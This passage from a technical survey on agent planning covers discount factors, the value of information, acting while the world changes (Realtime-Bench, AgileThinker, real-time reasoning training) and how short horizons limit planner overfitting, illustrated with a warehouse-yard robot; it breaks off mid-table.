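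| Discount factor γ | Diagnosis: tests | Diagnosis: difference in success (percentage points) | Bandit: inspections | Bandit: difference in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.8 | −1.6 | 2.1 | −4.8 |
| 0.95 | 6.1 | +1.0 | 2.1 | −3.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | +7.0 | 5.0 | +22.0 |
| 1 | 9.7 | +7.8 | 5.2 | +16.2 |

Each success rate comes from 500 runs, so chance could explain the small differences in the first two rows but not the jump between 0.95 and 0.99.

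The diagnosis task's settings explain why the change is so sharp. Suppose that, for each kind of test, the agent has seen two more results pointing one way than the other. It is then about 89% sure of its diagnosis, and announcing it is worth 3.15 on average. Searching three tests ahead without discounting, the agent values further testing at 3.20, including the bonus for information, so it continues. That value falls to 3.16 with γ = 0.99, which is still just enough to continue, and to 3.01 with γ = 0.95, so the agent stops. The reward-only planner gets no bonus and values further testing at 3.11 even without discounting, so it stops too.

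An agent that keeps testing until each kind of test shows a lead of three is right about 97% of the time. The calculation above suggests that discounting can make the agent stop sooner because every test delays the reward for the diagnosis, and even a 5% reduction in that reward can outweigh the small net benefit of another test. Cooper and Velasquez instead say that discounting cuts the effective horizon below the number of observations needed. But with γ = 0.95, the horizon is 1/(1 − γ) = 20 steps, about twice the number of tests the agent needs.

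A higher success rate doesn't always mean a much higher reward, because tests reduce the reward. With γ = 0.99, the two agents' average total rewards on the diagnosis task were almost the same (−1.56 and −1.65), while on the bandit task the information-valuing agent got a clearly higher reward (6.23 against 5.53). In a third task, with only one kind of observation and a penalty of 100 for a wrong choice, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor. The paper describes performance as robust to discounting in one passage, but the results support this only for the third task.

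The rewards reported in this experiment are undiscounted, so γ acts as a guidance discount factor. An engineer who lowers γ to save planning time may also make an agent stop looking too early.

### When longer sight makes planning worthwhile

Looking replaces planning in the door example, but in other cases each makes the other more useful. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, studied this with a simulated prey animal that had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. The predator moved 1.5 times as fast as the prey on average, chasing it 75% of the time and moving at random otherwise.

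Before each move, the planning prey simulated between 1 and 5,000 future states. In an open grid, which represented open water, it could see between one and five squares ahead. Seeing farther made no significant difference to survival when the prey simulated 100 states, but it made a large difference at 1,000 and 5,000. More information about the predator was of little use until the prey could simulate enough states to act on it.

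But planning in the open grid had no clear advantage over habit. The prey that relied on habit picked a route that had worked before and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did. It survived about as often as the prey that simulated 5,000 states, because the good routes were all similar and mostly followed the edges.

Planning clearly beat habit only when Mugan and MacIver added a moderate number of obstacles, which produced patches of open and closed ground. The prey could hide, double back or lure the predator to one side, and the best choice depended on what the predator did. When the researchers limited the prey's sight in these grids to at most five squares, planning lost much of its advantage. The prey then often had to plan for an average over all the places the predator might be, and made fatal mistakes.

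Prey that followed habits in enclosed areas and planned only while entering and crossing open ground survived at a rate not significantly different from that of prey that planned before every move.

Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning may have become more useful when vertebrates moved onto land, where they could see about 100 times as far as in water. *A short natural history of mental time travels*, a later review, describes the same contrast: most things a fish can see are already within striking distance, so reacting fast matters more than deliberating. The simulations make this evolutionary account plausible but can't show that it happened. The simulated prey also had a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator. Even with 5,000 states, it could search only about six moves ahead, while safety was at least fourteen moves away.

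Agents that don't plan may benefit much less from seeing farther. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) describes simulated animals without memory that search for food and hunt. It argues that widening their view from 7 by 7 squares to 9 by 9 would rarely change their best action.

MacIver's group later used live animals to test the idea of planning only in certain places. In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning*, Espinosa, Wink and colleagues (2022) had two mice cross an arena with obstacles while a robot chased them and blew a puff of air if it got close. The mice avoided the puff in 86% of 230 runs. In a simulation of the same arena, a standard planning algorithm had to examine 175,000 branches before each move to do as well.

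The researchers' own algorithm needed only about 100 branches. It considered new choices only where closed ground meets open ground, and took the shortest path between those places. At the mice's average speed, an agent had about 150 milliseconds to plan each move, enough for roughly 1,000 branches. When both algorithms were tested against the real robot, only the new one survived about as often as the mice. This shows how much computation an agent can save by planning only where its choices matter, though it doesn't show that mice plan in the same way.

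## What changes when the world keeps moving while the agent thinks?

The yard robot takes a picture of the yard and spends three seconds planning a path between two forklifts. In that time, a forklift driving at 2 metres per second moves six metres, so even the best path through the yard in the picture may lead into it. Such a plan is *stale*, meaning that the world has changed since the observation the agent based it on.

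Delay can also make the robot miss an opportunity. Suppose one second of planning finds a 30-second route through a gap between the forklifts, while three seconds finds a 25-second route through the same gap. If the forklifts stand still, planning for longer is better, because the total is 28 seconds instead of 31. But if the gap closes after two seconds and the way around takes 45, the total for planning longer is 48. The value of computation still applies here, but how much the robot loses by computing now depends on what everything else in the yard does in the meantime.

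### How much delay costs current AI models

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with 50 real-time tasks. Thirty take place on imitation websites (for example, winning an auction before the bidding closes) and twenty are video games. Six AI models attempted the tasks under three clocks. The paused clock stops the task while the model computes. The wall clock keeps the task running in real time. The token clock advances the task by one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, so faster hardware gives no advantage.

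Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at a high reasoning setting, each completed 70% of the tasks with the paused clock. Their success rates fell to 14% and 24%, respectively, with the wall clock, and to 30% and 34% with the token clock. So the models could solve most of these tasks, but often not in time.

More reasoning raised all six models' success rates when the task paused while they thought. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, rose from 42% to 58%. With the wall clock, more reasoning lowered its success rate from 16% to 8%. With the token clock, the effect varied by model. Claude Opus 5 fell from 44% to 30%, while Kimi-K3 rose from 24% to 36%.

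Answering quickly isn't enough either. In a wider wall-clock test of 12 models, the best success rate was 44%. GPT-6 Astra was the most reliable, completing 36% of the tasks in all three attempts. Jev 1.13, a model built for fast decisions, answered in under a second but scored only 8%.

Tang and colleagues used an AI judge to sort the 2,326 failed attempts, and it attributed 41% of them to timing problems. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds to move but kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol closed the bookings for two cancelled cruises, and then an update reopened one of them. The model received the new screen six seconds later but moved on, still acting on the old one.

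### When to wait, and how much of a plan to commit to

According to O'Ceallaigh and Ruml in *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, an agent that plans and acts at the same time must decide whether to stand still and plan for longer or act on its unfinished plan. If it acts, it must also decide how many steps of the plan to commit to.

In one study, an agent searches for a path to a goal and can keep searching while it moves. Planning during a move therefore adds no delay, but standing still does. The performance measure is the total time from the request to the agent's arrival at the goal.

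The agent waits if it expects the extra search to save more time than the pause takes. To predict the saving, it treats its estimate for each possible move as uncertain and calculates how much that estimate is likely to change with more search.

To decide how much of its planned path to commit to, the agent checks the points where it could still switch to another promising path. It commits only as far as the first point where more search looks worthwhile. If it commits to a shorter stretch, it may have to repeat some of its search, and it has less time to plan while moving.

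O'Ceallaigh and Ruml tested these rules on four small maps. The table shows the total time in steps, where one step is the time a single move takes.

| Map | Plans the whole path before moving | Looks one step ahead | Always commits to all it has planned | Decides when to wait | Decides when to wait and how much to commit to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dead ends | 166 | 3,108 | 5,322 | 970 | 241 |
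| One wide wall | 102 | 241 | 717 | 101 | 140 |
| Many small obstacles | 29,578 | 2,999 | 2,997 | 2,997 | 2,997 |
| Winding corridor with a quicker way around | 177 | 1,974 | 638 | 161 | 161 |

Planning the whole path works well on three of the maps, but on the map with many small obstacles, the agent stands still for 27,180 steps while it looks for the best of many nearly equal paths. The agent that makes both decisions never took more than 1.5 times as long as the best method.

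The method that decides only how much to commit to did badly on some of these maps, taking 4,794 steps on the winding corridor. But it beat every other method in a larger test with a traffic game, where the agent can't stand still. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml admit that their estimates of how search will shift the agent's beliefs are remarkably poor, and they are surprised that the rules work as well as they do.

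Robots controlled by neural networks face the same question about commitment, because many of these networks output a *chunk* of several actions at a time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of π₀, a network that predicts 50 actions. A robot using it at 50 actions a second carries out 25 of them, which takes half a second, and then replans. According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), a robot that carries out more of each chunk responds less to new information, but one that switches chunks often may move jerkily, for example if the old chunk goes above an obstacle and the new one below it.

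*Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) calculates how stale these actions get when the robot keeps moving while it computes. If computing a chunk takes d steps and the robot carries out e steps of each chunk, every action relies on an observation between d and d + e steps old. Suppose each step lasts 20 milliseconds, the computation takes 100 milliseconds and the robot carries out 25 actions from each chunk. Then d is 5, e is 25 and the oldest observation is 30 steps old, or 600 milliseconds. A forklift at 2 metres per second moves 1.2 metres in that time, even though the robot acts 50 times a second.

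Most of these robots use a fixed commitment length, but *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) lists several recent methods that adjust it. One varies the length with the network's uncertainty about its actions, and another learns the value of several lengths.

### Starting to act before the plan is complete

Some opportunities disappear before the agent has a complete plan. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a traveller who must reach an airport terminal within 30 minutes.

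A train leaves in 6 minutes and the ride takes 22. It arrives next to the right terminal with probability 0.8, and otherwise the traveller needs another 10 minutes on a bus and will be late. Calling a taxi takes 2 minutes, the drive takes 20, and paying takes either 1 or 10, with equal probability. Working out the rest of the train plan takes 8 minutes, and working out the rest of the taxi plan takes either 4 or 8, with equal probability.

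If the traveller must finish planning before leaving, the train is useless because it departs too soon. The taxi works only if its plan takes 4 minutes to complete and paying takes 1 minute, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A traveller who may leave earlier can spend 4 minutes on the taxi plan, which produces a plan that works with probability 0.25. Otherwise, the traveller boards the train and works out the rest on the way, which succeeds with probability 0.8. The overall chance of success is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. Most of the gain comes from being able to board with an unfinished plan, since taking the train without trying the taxi plan first already gives a 0.8 chance of success.

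An early action can rule out every plan that would have worked. Once the train has left, the traveller can't go back for the taxi. In *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024) found this to be a serious problem when they built a planner that acts while it searches. Early in a search, the planner's estimates of which plans will succeed can be far off. If it is only searching, these errors waste a little effort, but if it is also acting, a wrong decision often leaves it with no workable plan.

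Coles and colleagues therefore made the planner consider, before it commits to an action, what further search might reveal. Their planner did better than one that must finish planning before it acts, but only under strong time pressure. In their example of such pressure, a car with a truck backing towards it should move out of the way now and plan the rest of its journey later.

### Running several computations at once

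An agent that can't pause the world needs some default behaviour while it computes, such as standing still or repeating its last action. In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) divide the agent's lost reward, measured against the best possible behaviour at every step, into three parts. The agent loses some reward because it is still learning, some because the default behaviour is in control while it computes, and some because its own actions arrive late.

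Suppose the yard changes ten times a second and the robot's neural network takes one second to choose an action. With one copy of the network, the robot chooses an action for only one step in ten. If it runs ten copies and starts them a tenth of a second apart, an action is ready at every step. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the time each one takes to choose an action.

This removes the loss from default behaviour, but every action still relies on an observation that is one second old. How much that matters depends on how predictable the world is. In the worst-case formula of Riemer and colleagues, the loss per decision from delay grows with

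1 − pⁿ

where n is the number of steps the computation takes and p is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. If p is 0.99, this quantity is about 0.10 for a delay of 10 steps and 0.45 for a delay of 60. In a fully predictable world, p is 1 and the loss is zero, because the agent can aim its action at the state the world will be in when the action arrives.

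Their experiments with video games fit this account. In Tetris, agents with one process did no better than random play if their networks had a million parameters or more. Agents with staggered copies did much better, even with about a billion parameters. In the Atari game Krull, which is fairly predictable, agents beat human players despite significant delay. In Boxing, where the opponent is very unpredictable, delay made it hard for agents to keep up with human players.

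The researchers gave each process its own processor core. The yard robot has only one processor, so ten processes sharing it would each take about ten times as long. Staggering therefore helps an agent that can add hardware, but not one that has to divide a fixed amount of computation.

### A fast model and a slow model in parallel

An agent can run a fast model and a slow one side by side, instead of running copies of one network. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* with the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears. In Overcooked, the player cooks with a partner who follows a separate script. The game advances one step in the time it takes to generate 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, depending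 on the setting. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game uses a default, such as continuing straight ahead.

The reactive agent chose one action per step using DeepSeek-V3, a language model that answers without long reasoning. The planning agent wrote a sequence of actions using DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, and could take several steps to write it. Scores run from 0 to 1.

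With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on the easy games to 0.15 on the hard ones. In one game of Snake, it went for the nearest food and trapped itself. At medium difficulty, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 with 4,000. In the same game of Snake, it hit a wall because the snake had kept moving while it planned from an earlier position.

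Wen and colleagues then combined the two models in an agent called AgileThinker. Suppose each step lasts 8,000 tokens and the fast model gets a budget of 2,000. One step then goes as follows:

1. R1 continues reasoning, possibly about a state of the game from several steps ago.
2. After the time it takes to generate 6,000 tokens, V3 starts. It reads the current state of the game and whatever R1 has written so far, even if R1 hasn't finished.
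3. V3 has up to 2,000 tokens to choose an action, while R1 keeps reasoning.
4. The game carries out V3's action and moves on.

The two models run in parallel, so V3's 2,000-token budget doesn't reduce the number of tokens R1 can generate. The budget only determines when V3 starts. With a larger budget, V3 starts earlier and has less of R1's reasoning to read. If V3 then finishes early, it sits idle while R1 produces reasoning that comes too late for that step. With a smaller budget, V3 may run out of tokens before it has chosen an action.

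The best budget was therefore close to the number of tokens V3 used for its longest answers when nothing cut them short, about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in Snake and Overcooked. V3 may have needed more in Freeway because it had to work out when the cars in up to eight lanes would pass. AgileThinker beat both single-model agents over a broad range of budgets, so the budget didn't have to be exact.

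AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games got harder, and from 0.90 to 0.58 as the time per step got shorter. Running two models at once uses more computation, so Wen and colleagues tested a version in which the models took turns and generated no more tokens in total than a single model. This version scored 0.72 in Freeway, 0.58 in Snake and 0.85 in Overcooked, while the reactive agent scored 0.32, 0.49 and 0.37. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining fast and slow reasoning, not from the extra computation.

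Combining planning with reacting, as AgileThinker does, isn't always best. With 32,000 tokens per step, planning alone scored 0.96 in Snake, while AgileThinker scored 0.83. On the easy level, the reactive agent did slightly better than AgileThinker in both Freeway and Snake. AgileThinker kept its advantage when the researchers ran the games in real time, but each step lasted six minutes, long enough for a forklift to cross the yard many times.

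### Training one model under time pressure

AgileThinker's designer has to choose the split between thinking and acting in advance. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, instead trained a single small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose for itself when to keep reasoning and when to act. They used Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing traffic, with only 50 to 400 tokens per step. Their method, *real-time reasoning training*, combines three techniques:

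- **Real-time practice.** The game keeps moving during training, so the model learns from what happens when its actions come too late.
- **Observations during reasoning.** The researchers insert each new state of the game into the model's text as soon as it appears, even if the model is in the middle of its reasoning. Otherwise the model would see the new state only after acting, and might finish its reasoning about a stale one.
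- **Gradually increasing speed.** Training starts with 1,600 tokens per step and shortens the steps in stages until they reach the target length.

The researchers added these techniques one at a time and measured the reward in Snake, where 1 is the maximum. Each row of the table also includes the techniques in the rows above it.

| Training | Familiar tasks: 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 | New task: 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 |
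|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + Real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + Observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + Gradually increasing speed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Real-time practice made the largest difference overall. Observations during reasoning helped a lot at 200 tokens per step but little at the higher speeds. There, gradually increasing speed helped more, at least on familiar tasks. Because the researchers added the techniques in a fixed order, the table doesn't show how much each would help on its own.

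Across both games and all speeds, the full method beat the strongest method without real-time training by an average of 33% on familiar tasks and 55% on new ones. These figures appear to be percentage points of the maximum reward. On familiar tasks, the strongest method without real-time training was a model trained to act without reasoning.

### Should the split be fixed or learned?

Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker, which earned only 18% of the maximum reward on new tasks. Their version worked under very different conditions from the original, so the result is weaker evidence against a fixed split than it looks.

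Wen and colleagues used large DeepSeek models and allowed at least 4,000 tokens per step. Schneider and colleagues built AgileThinker from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and allowed at most 400. In the original tests, V3 did badly even with a budget of 500 tokens, more than a full step in the new tests. The small model may give shorter answers, but it had been trained only in games that waited for it, while the competing model had been trained at the speed of the test. The result shows that adding a fast model doesn't make up for a lack of training at this speed, but not how a fixed split would do if both of AgileThinker's models had the same training.

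S1, a method that puts a fixed limit on reasoning, is a fairer comparison. Schneider and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with this limit, so that it always acted before the next step. The table shows the results on the new Frogger task. A *failure by inaction* means something hit the frog while the model was still reasoning.

| Tokens per step | Games won with a fixed limit | Games won with learned timing | Failures by inaction with learned timing |
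|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 97.2% | 94.6% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 27.8% | 91.8% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 27.3% | 88.3% | 11.6% |
| 50 | 24.2% | 69.3% | 19.0% |

The model with the fixed limit never lost by failing to act, but at 200 tokens or fewer it usually lost by making a bad move. The model with learned timing could reason for several steps while the frog was safe and act at once when a car approached. Some of its advantage probably comes from the gradual increase in speed, which the fixed-limit model didn't get, but the gap is so large that choosing when to think probably accounts for much of it. At 400 tokens, where there was usually enough time to reason within a step, the fixed-limit model did slightly better.

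A learned split is harder to train in the physical world. Schneider and colleagues note that their method needs control over how fast the environment moves, and nobody can slow down real traffic early in a robot's training. A designer could train the robot in a simulated yard, but the timing it learned there might not suit the real one. They also tested only one small model, in simple games. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) also trains an agent to choose when to reason, but its tasks are divided into turns, so it doesn't test what happens when the world changes while the agent is reasoning.

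A fixed split needs no such training, and an engineer can check in advance that an action will always be ready in time. This matters most where inaction is dangerous. With 50 tokens per step, the model with learned timing failed by inaction in almost a fifth of its games, and in the yard each such failure could cause a collision. The robot's designer should therefore reserve a fixed part of the processor's time for braking and use a learned split only for the rest.

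## How far ahead should a simulation run?

Once the yard robot has set aside computing time for planning, it has to decide how many steps ahead to simulate. If its model is accurate, the main drawback of a long simulation is the computation it takes. With three options at each step, a processor that checks a million paths a second would need 0.06 seconds for the 59,049 paths of ten steps, but almost an hour for the roughly 3.5 billion paths of twenty. When several paths lead to the same state, the planner can save work by computing what follows only once, though this helps less in a yard with 64 million states.

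### What stopping early can lose

A planner that stops after H steps ignores every later reward. Researchers call the resulting loss *truncation loss*. If each reward lies between zero and some maximum, the share of the maximum total value that lies beyond step H is

γᴴ

A simulation needs 44 steps to cover 99% of the maximum value when the discount factor γ is 0.9, 459 steps when γ is 0.99 and 4,603 when γ is 0.999. These horizons are about 4.6 times the rule-of-thumb horizon of 1/(1 − γ). With three choices at each step, checking every 44-step path at a million paths a second would take about 31 million years.

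This share is a worst case, because ignored rewards only matter if they differ between the options. If both routes lead to the same gate at the same time, whatever happens after the gate can't change the choice between them. But a small share can still matter if an ignored reward or penalty is large. With γ = 0.99, an event 459 steps away has a weight of about 0.01, so a certain collision worth −500 would count as −5, half the size of an immediate delivery worth 10.

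### How planners deal with what lies beyond the cut-off

The most common remedy is to estimate the value of the state where the simulation stops and add it to the simulated rewards. The agent in the earlier example took the short path because it simulated only five steps of each of the three paths. With γ = 0.999, the state it reaches after five steps is worth about 11,000 on the long path and 2,000 on the short one. An agent that could estimate these values even roughly would take the long path without simulating any further. With perfect estimates, it would need to simulate only one step.

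*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) lists three ways to estimate the value of the state where a simulation stops: rules written by people, neural networks trained to predict the value, and random playouts, in which the program finishes the game with random moves and records the result. An error in this estimate changes the plan's calculated value by γᴴ times the error, where γ is the discount factor and H is the number of steps simulated. With γ = 0.99 and a 50-step simulation, about 60% of the error remains, so a patient planner still depends heavily on good estimates.

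A planner can also use coarser time steps. If the robot holds each choice for ten steps, 59,049 paths cover 100 steps instead of ten. The discount factor for each choice must then be 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, to give the same weights as γ = 0.99 per step. But the robot can't plan a change of direction within a block of ten steps, so coarse steps suit the route to the gate better than dodging forklifts.

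Selective search spends more of the simulation on promising options. If the planner could safely discard one of the three options at every step, it could search 15 steps ahead with fewer paths than a full ten-step search needs. The most widely used method of this kind for large problems is *Monte Carlo tree search*, usually in a version called UCT. It repeats the following steps until time runs out:

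1. Start at the current state and move down the tree of possible futures. At each state, choose the option with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus for having few visits.
2. On reaching a state that isn't in the tree yet, add it and estimate its value.
3. Use this estimate to update the average of every state on the way there.

UCT then takes the action with the best average. It finds the best action if given unlimited time, but Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a proof that in the worst case the time needed grows faster than exponentially with depth.

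### When a short horizon loses little

In some problems, planning further ahead stops making a difference. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) uses the term *Blackwell discount factor* for the value of γ above which the best policy no longer changes. Every problem with a finite number of states and actions has one. In the three-path example, it is about 0.909, so a planner with γ = 0.92 chooses the same path as one with γ = 0.999, although its horizon is 12.5 steps instead of 1,000.

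With a hard cut-off and no discounting or value estimates, the long path scores higher only if the simulation covers at least 17 steps.

An agent rarely knows the Blackwell factor in advance, but some features of a problem limit what a short horizon can lose. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identified several, including these two:

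- **Value variation (κ)** is the largest difference in value between any two states if the agent follows the best policy for the planner's γ. It is low if it doesn't matter much where the agent is.
- **Action variation (d)** measures how much the choice of action affects the next state. For two actions in the same state, add up the absolute differences between their probabilities of leading to each next state, and take the largest total over all states and pairs of actions. It is 0 if actions have no effect on the next state and 2 if some pair of actions leads to entirely different states.

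For a planner with an accurate model, the loss from using a discount factor γ below γₑ, the one used for evaluation, is at most

(d/2) × κ × (γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ) × (1 − γₑ(1 − d/2))]

Lefebvre and Durand use the Blackwell factor as γₑ in this bound. If γₑ is 0.99, γ is 0.9 and rewards are between 0 and 1, an agent can earn at most 100. The bound on the loss is 90 if d is 2 and κ has its maximum value of 10. It falls to 9 if κ is 1, and to 4.5 if d is also 0.02. If d is 0, the agent loses nothing by using a short horizon and can take the highest immediate reward. Their example is a system that recommends products, if its recommendations don't affect the results of later ones.

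The yard robot's moves determine where it ends up, so d is 2. Whether the robot can plan over a short horizon therefore depends on κ. κ is low if the robot can undo any wrong turn within a few steps. A one-way ramp into a dead end makes κ high, because the states at the top and bottom of the ramp have very different values.

### Why errors in the model favour shorter plans

The discussion so far has assumed an accurate model, but an agent usually has to learn its model from limited experience. Errors then build up over a long simulation because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. If a model has a 2% chance of getting each step wrong and never recovers from a mistake, the chance that the simulation is still right is 82% after 10 steps, 36% after 50 and 13% after 100.

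A planner also tends to choose plans based on these errors. Suppose the yard has 64 long routes, each with three gates that are open half the time, and the robot has checked each gate twice. For any one route, the chance that all three gates were open both times is 1 in 64. On average, then, one route will look completely reliable, though its real chance of being open is 1/8.

Each route ends in a reward of 5, eight steps away. The robot could instead collect a nearby reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, the model's estimate of the lucky route's value is 4.6, so the robot takes it, but its true value is only about 0.58. With γ = 0.7, the estimate falls to 0.29 and the robot takes the nearby reward, which is the better choice even when judged with γ = 0.99. The robot chooses better because the lower γ shrinks the distant reward, although its model of the gates is no more accurate.

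This is a form of *overfitting*, which means fitting a choice to chance patterns in the data. It also happens whenever someone picks the highest of many noisy forecasts.

Jiang and colleagues, whose 2015 paper separated the guidance discount factor from the evaluation discount factor, proved that a higher guidance γ gives the planner more scope for overfitting. They fixed the rewards and counted the policies that would be best under at least one set of transition probabilities. With γ = 0 and no ties, only one policy qualifies, because the agent takes the highest immediate reward whatever happens next. Raising γ never removes a policy from the list. If the maximum reward isn't available in every state, then for γ close enough to 1 the list contains at least

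Aˢ⁻²

policies, where A is the number of actions and s the number of states. With two actions and ten states, this is 256 out of 1,024.

The proof shows why so many policies can be optimal for a patient planner. For almost any policy, there is a possible world where following it leads to the best state forever and any other action leads to a worse state forever. If γ is high enough, this permanent difference outweighs all immediate rewards, so the policy is optimal. A patient planner with a poor model may wrongly conclude that it is in such a world.

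### The planning-loss bound

Jiang and colleagues combined the loss from a short horizon and the loss from a poor model into one bound. Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, and has observed the result of every action in every state n times. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss in any state is at most the sum of

horizon term = R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)]

and

model term = [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2sAN/δ) / (2n)]

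where N is the number of policies on the list for that γ. The horizon term falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The model term rises with γ, partly because N grows but mostly because of the factor 1/(1 − γ)². One power of 1/(1 − γ) is there because a wrong prediction can misjudge all the value that follows it. The other is there because the model can make such an error at every later step. More data shrinks the model term, so the best γ rises.

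The table shows both terms for ten states, two actions, R = 1, γₑ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. It counts all 1,024 policies, except at γ = 0, where there is only one.

| Guidance γ | Horizon term | Model term, n = 1,000 | Model term, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| 0.7 | 96.7 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1,650 | 52 |

Among these values, the bound is lowest at γ = 0.7 with a thousand observations and at γ = 0.99 with a million. But it is extremely loose. No agent can lose more than 100 here, yet the horizon term alone is 90 at γ = 0.9, and with a thousand observations the bound never guarantees a loss below 98. The bound therefore explains why a shorter horizon might help, but it is too loose to use for choosing one.

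Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) reached a similar view in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that the bound favours an intermediate γ only for a relatively narrow range of sample sizes, but that the advantage of an intermediate γ is much more robust in actual problems. They also answered a question the 2015 paper left open, whether the number of candidate policies jumps suddenly at some γ. In random problems it grew gradually, so lowering γ a little removes only a few policies.

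### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Every action could lead to five next states. For each MDP they generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 random ten-step trajectories. They built a model from each dataset, planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and evaluated every plan with γₑ = 0.99.

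The loss was U-shaped in γ because agents ignored too much of the future when γ was very low and overfitted when it was very high. The best γ rose with the amount of data in almost all the MDPs, but its average stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65. That corresponds to a planning horizon of two or three steps, although the agents were judged over a horizon of 100 steps.

Copying such short horizons elsewhere would be a mistake, because random problems penalize them only lightly. Lefebvre and Durand used similar problems, with exact models, and found that even an agent with γ = 0 lost no more than about 4% of the achievable value on average. In the three-path example, however, taking the short path loses 81% if the owner judges results with γ = 0.99. The experiments are good evidence that the best horizon gets longer as the model improves, but not of how long it should be in a yard with dead ends.

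An agent can use its own data to choose γ. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, built a model from two of them and planned with each candidate γ. They used γₑ to score the policies in a model built from the remaining part, and repeated the process so that each part was used once for scoring. Across 10,000 random MDPs, choosing γ this way performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every data size. They warn that the scores can be misleading when the part used for scoring is small. A few observations can make the world look more predictable than it is, which may favour short-sighted policies.

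A planner can also avoid overfitting without lowering γ. Arumugam and colleagues kept the discount factor at 0.99 but made the planner assume that a fraction ε of its actions would be random. This makes it harder to tailor a policy to the model's errors. For example, a route that works only if every turn goes exactly as predicted looks worse if one turn in ten might go wrong. As with γ, an intermediate value did best, but the best ε fell as the data grew, while the best γ rose. For the yard robot this might be the better tool, since it can discourage fragile plans without making a distant delivery count for less.

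Limited computation can have the same effect as limited data. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT on RockSample, a test problem in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, using 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision. An intermediate search depth always earned the most, and the best depth rose with the number of trajectories. Although the planner's model was accurate, its search tree sampled only some of what could happen, and a deeper tree spread the samples more thinly. So a bounded agent may do better with a shorter simulation even when it has time for a longer one.

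### Horizons when the agent can't see the whole state

Lefebvre and Durand argue that a short horizon is more often good enough if the agent sees only part of the state. They took 10,000 random MDPs with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The Blackwell factor tended to fall as the agent saw less. With only one observation, the agent has to take the same action in every state, and γ = 0 is enough to find the best one.

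They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With exact sensors, the highest discount factor they tried, 0.98, worked best. With a little noise in the sensors, lower values could do better. With a lot of noise, the agents couldn't learn the task at any value.

These results apply to agents that can't do much to improve their poor view. In the random MDPs, the agent chose its action from its latest observation alone, so it couldn't gain anything by gathering information over several steps. But in Cooper and Velasquez's diagnosis task, the agent could run more tests, and a lower γ made it stop testing too soon. Similarly, the yard robot shouldn't shorten its horizon because of a dirty camera if it could stop and clean the lens.

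Using one horizon for every state may also waste computation. Lefebvre and Durand point out that a few states can make the Blackwell factor very high for the whole problem. They suggest choosing the discount factor state by state but leave this to future work. The yard robot might simulate far ahead at the top of the one-way ramp and only briefly in open parts of the yard. It could also stop a simulation early when the simulation enters an area where the model has been unreliable, and use a cautious value estimate from there.

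### Accurate steps don't guarantee good long plans

Choosing the model with the smallest error per step can fail, even though errors build up step by step. Singh (2026) found such a case in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*. Singh rebuilt LeWorldModel, which learns from images to predict what will happen next, and tested it in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. A planner used the model to steer an agent to a position from a recorded journey, either 25 or 100 frames after the start.

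The table compares three versions of the model. An error of 1 is as bad as assuming that nothing moves.

| Model | One-step error | Near goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
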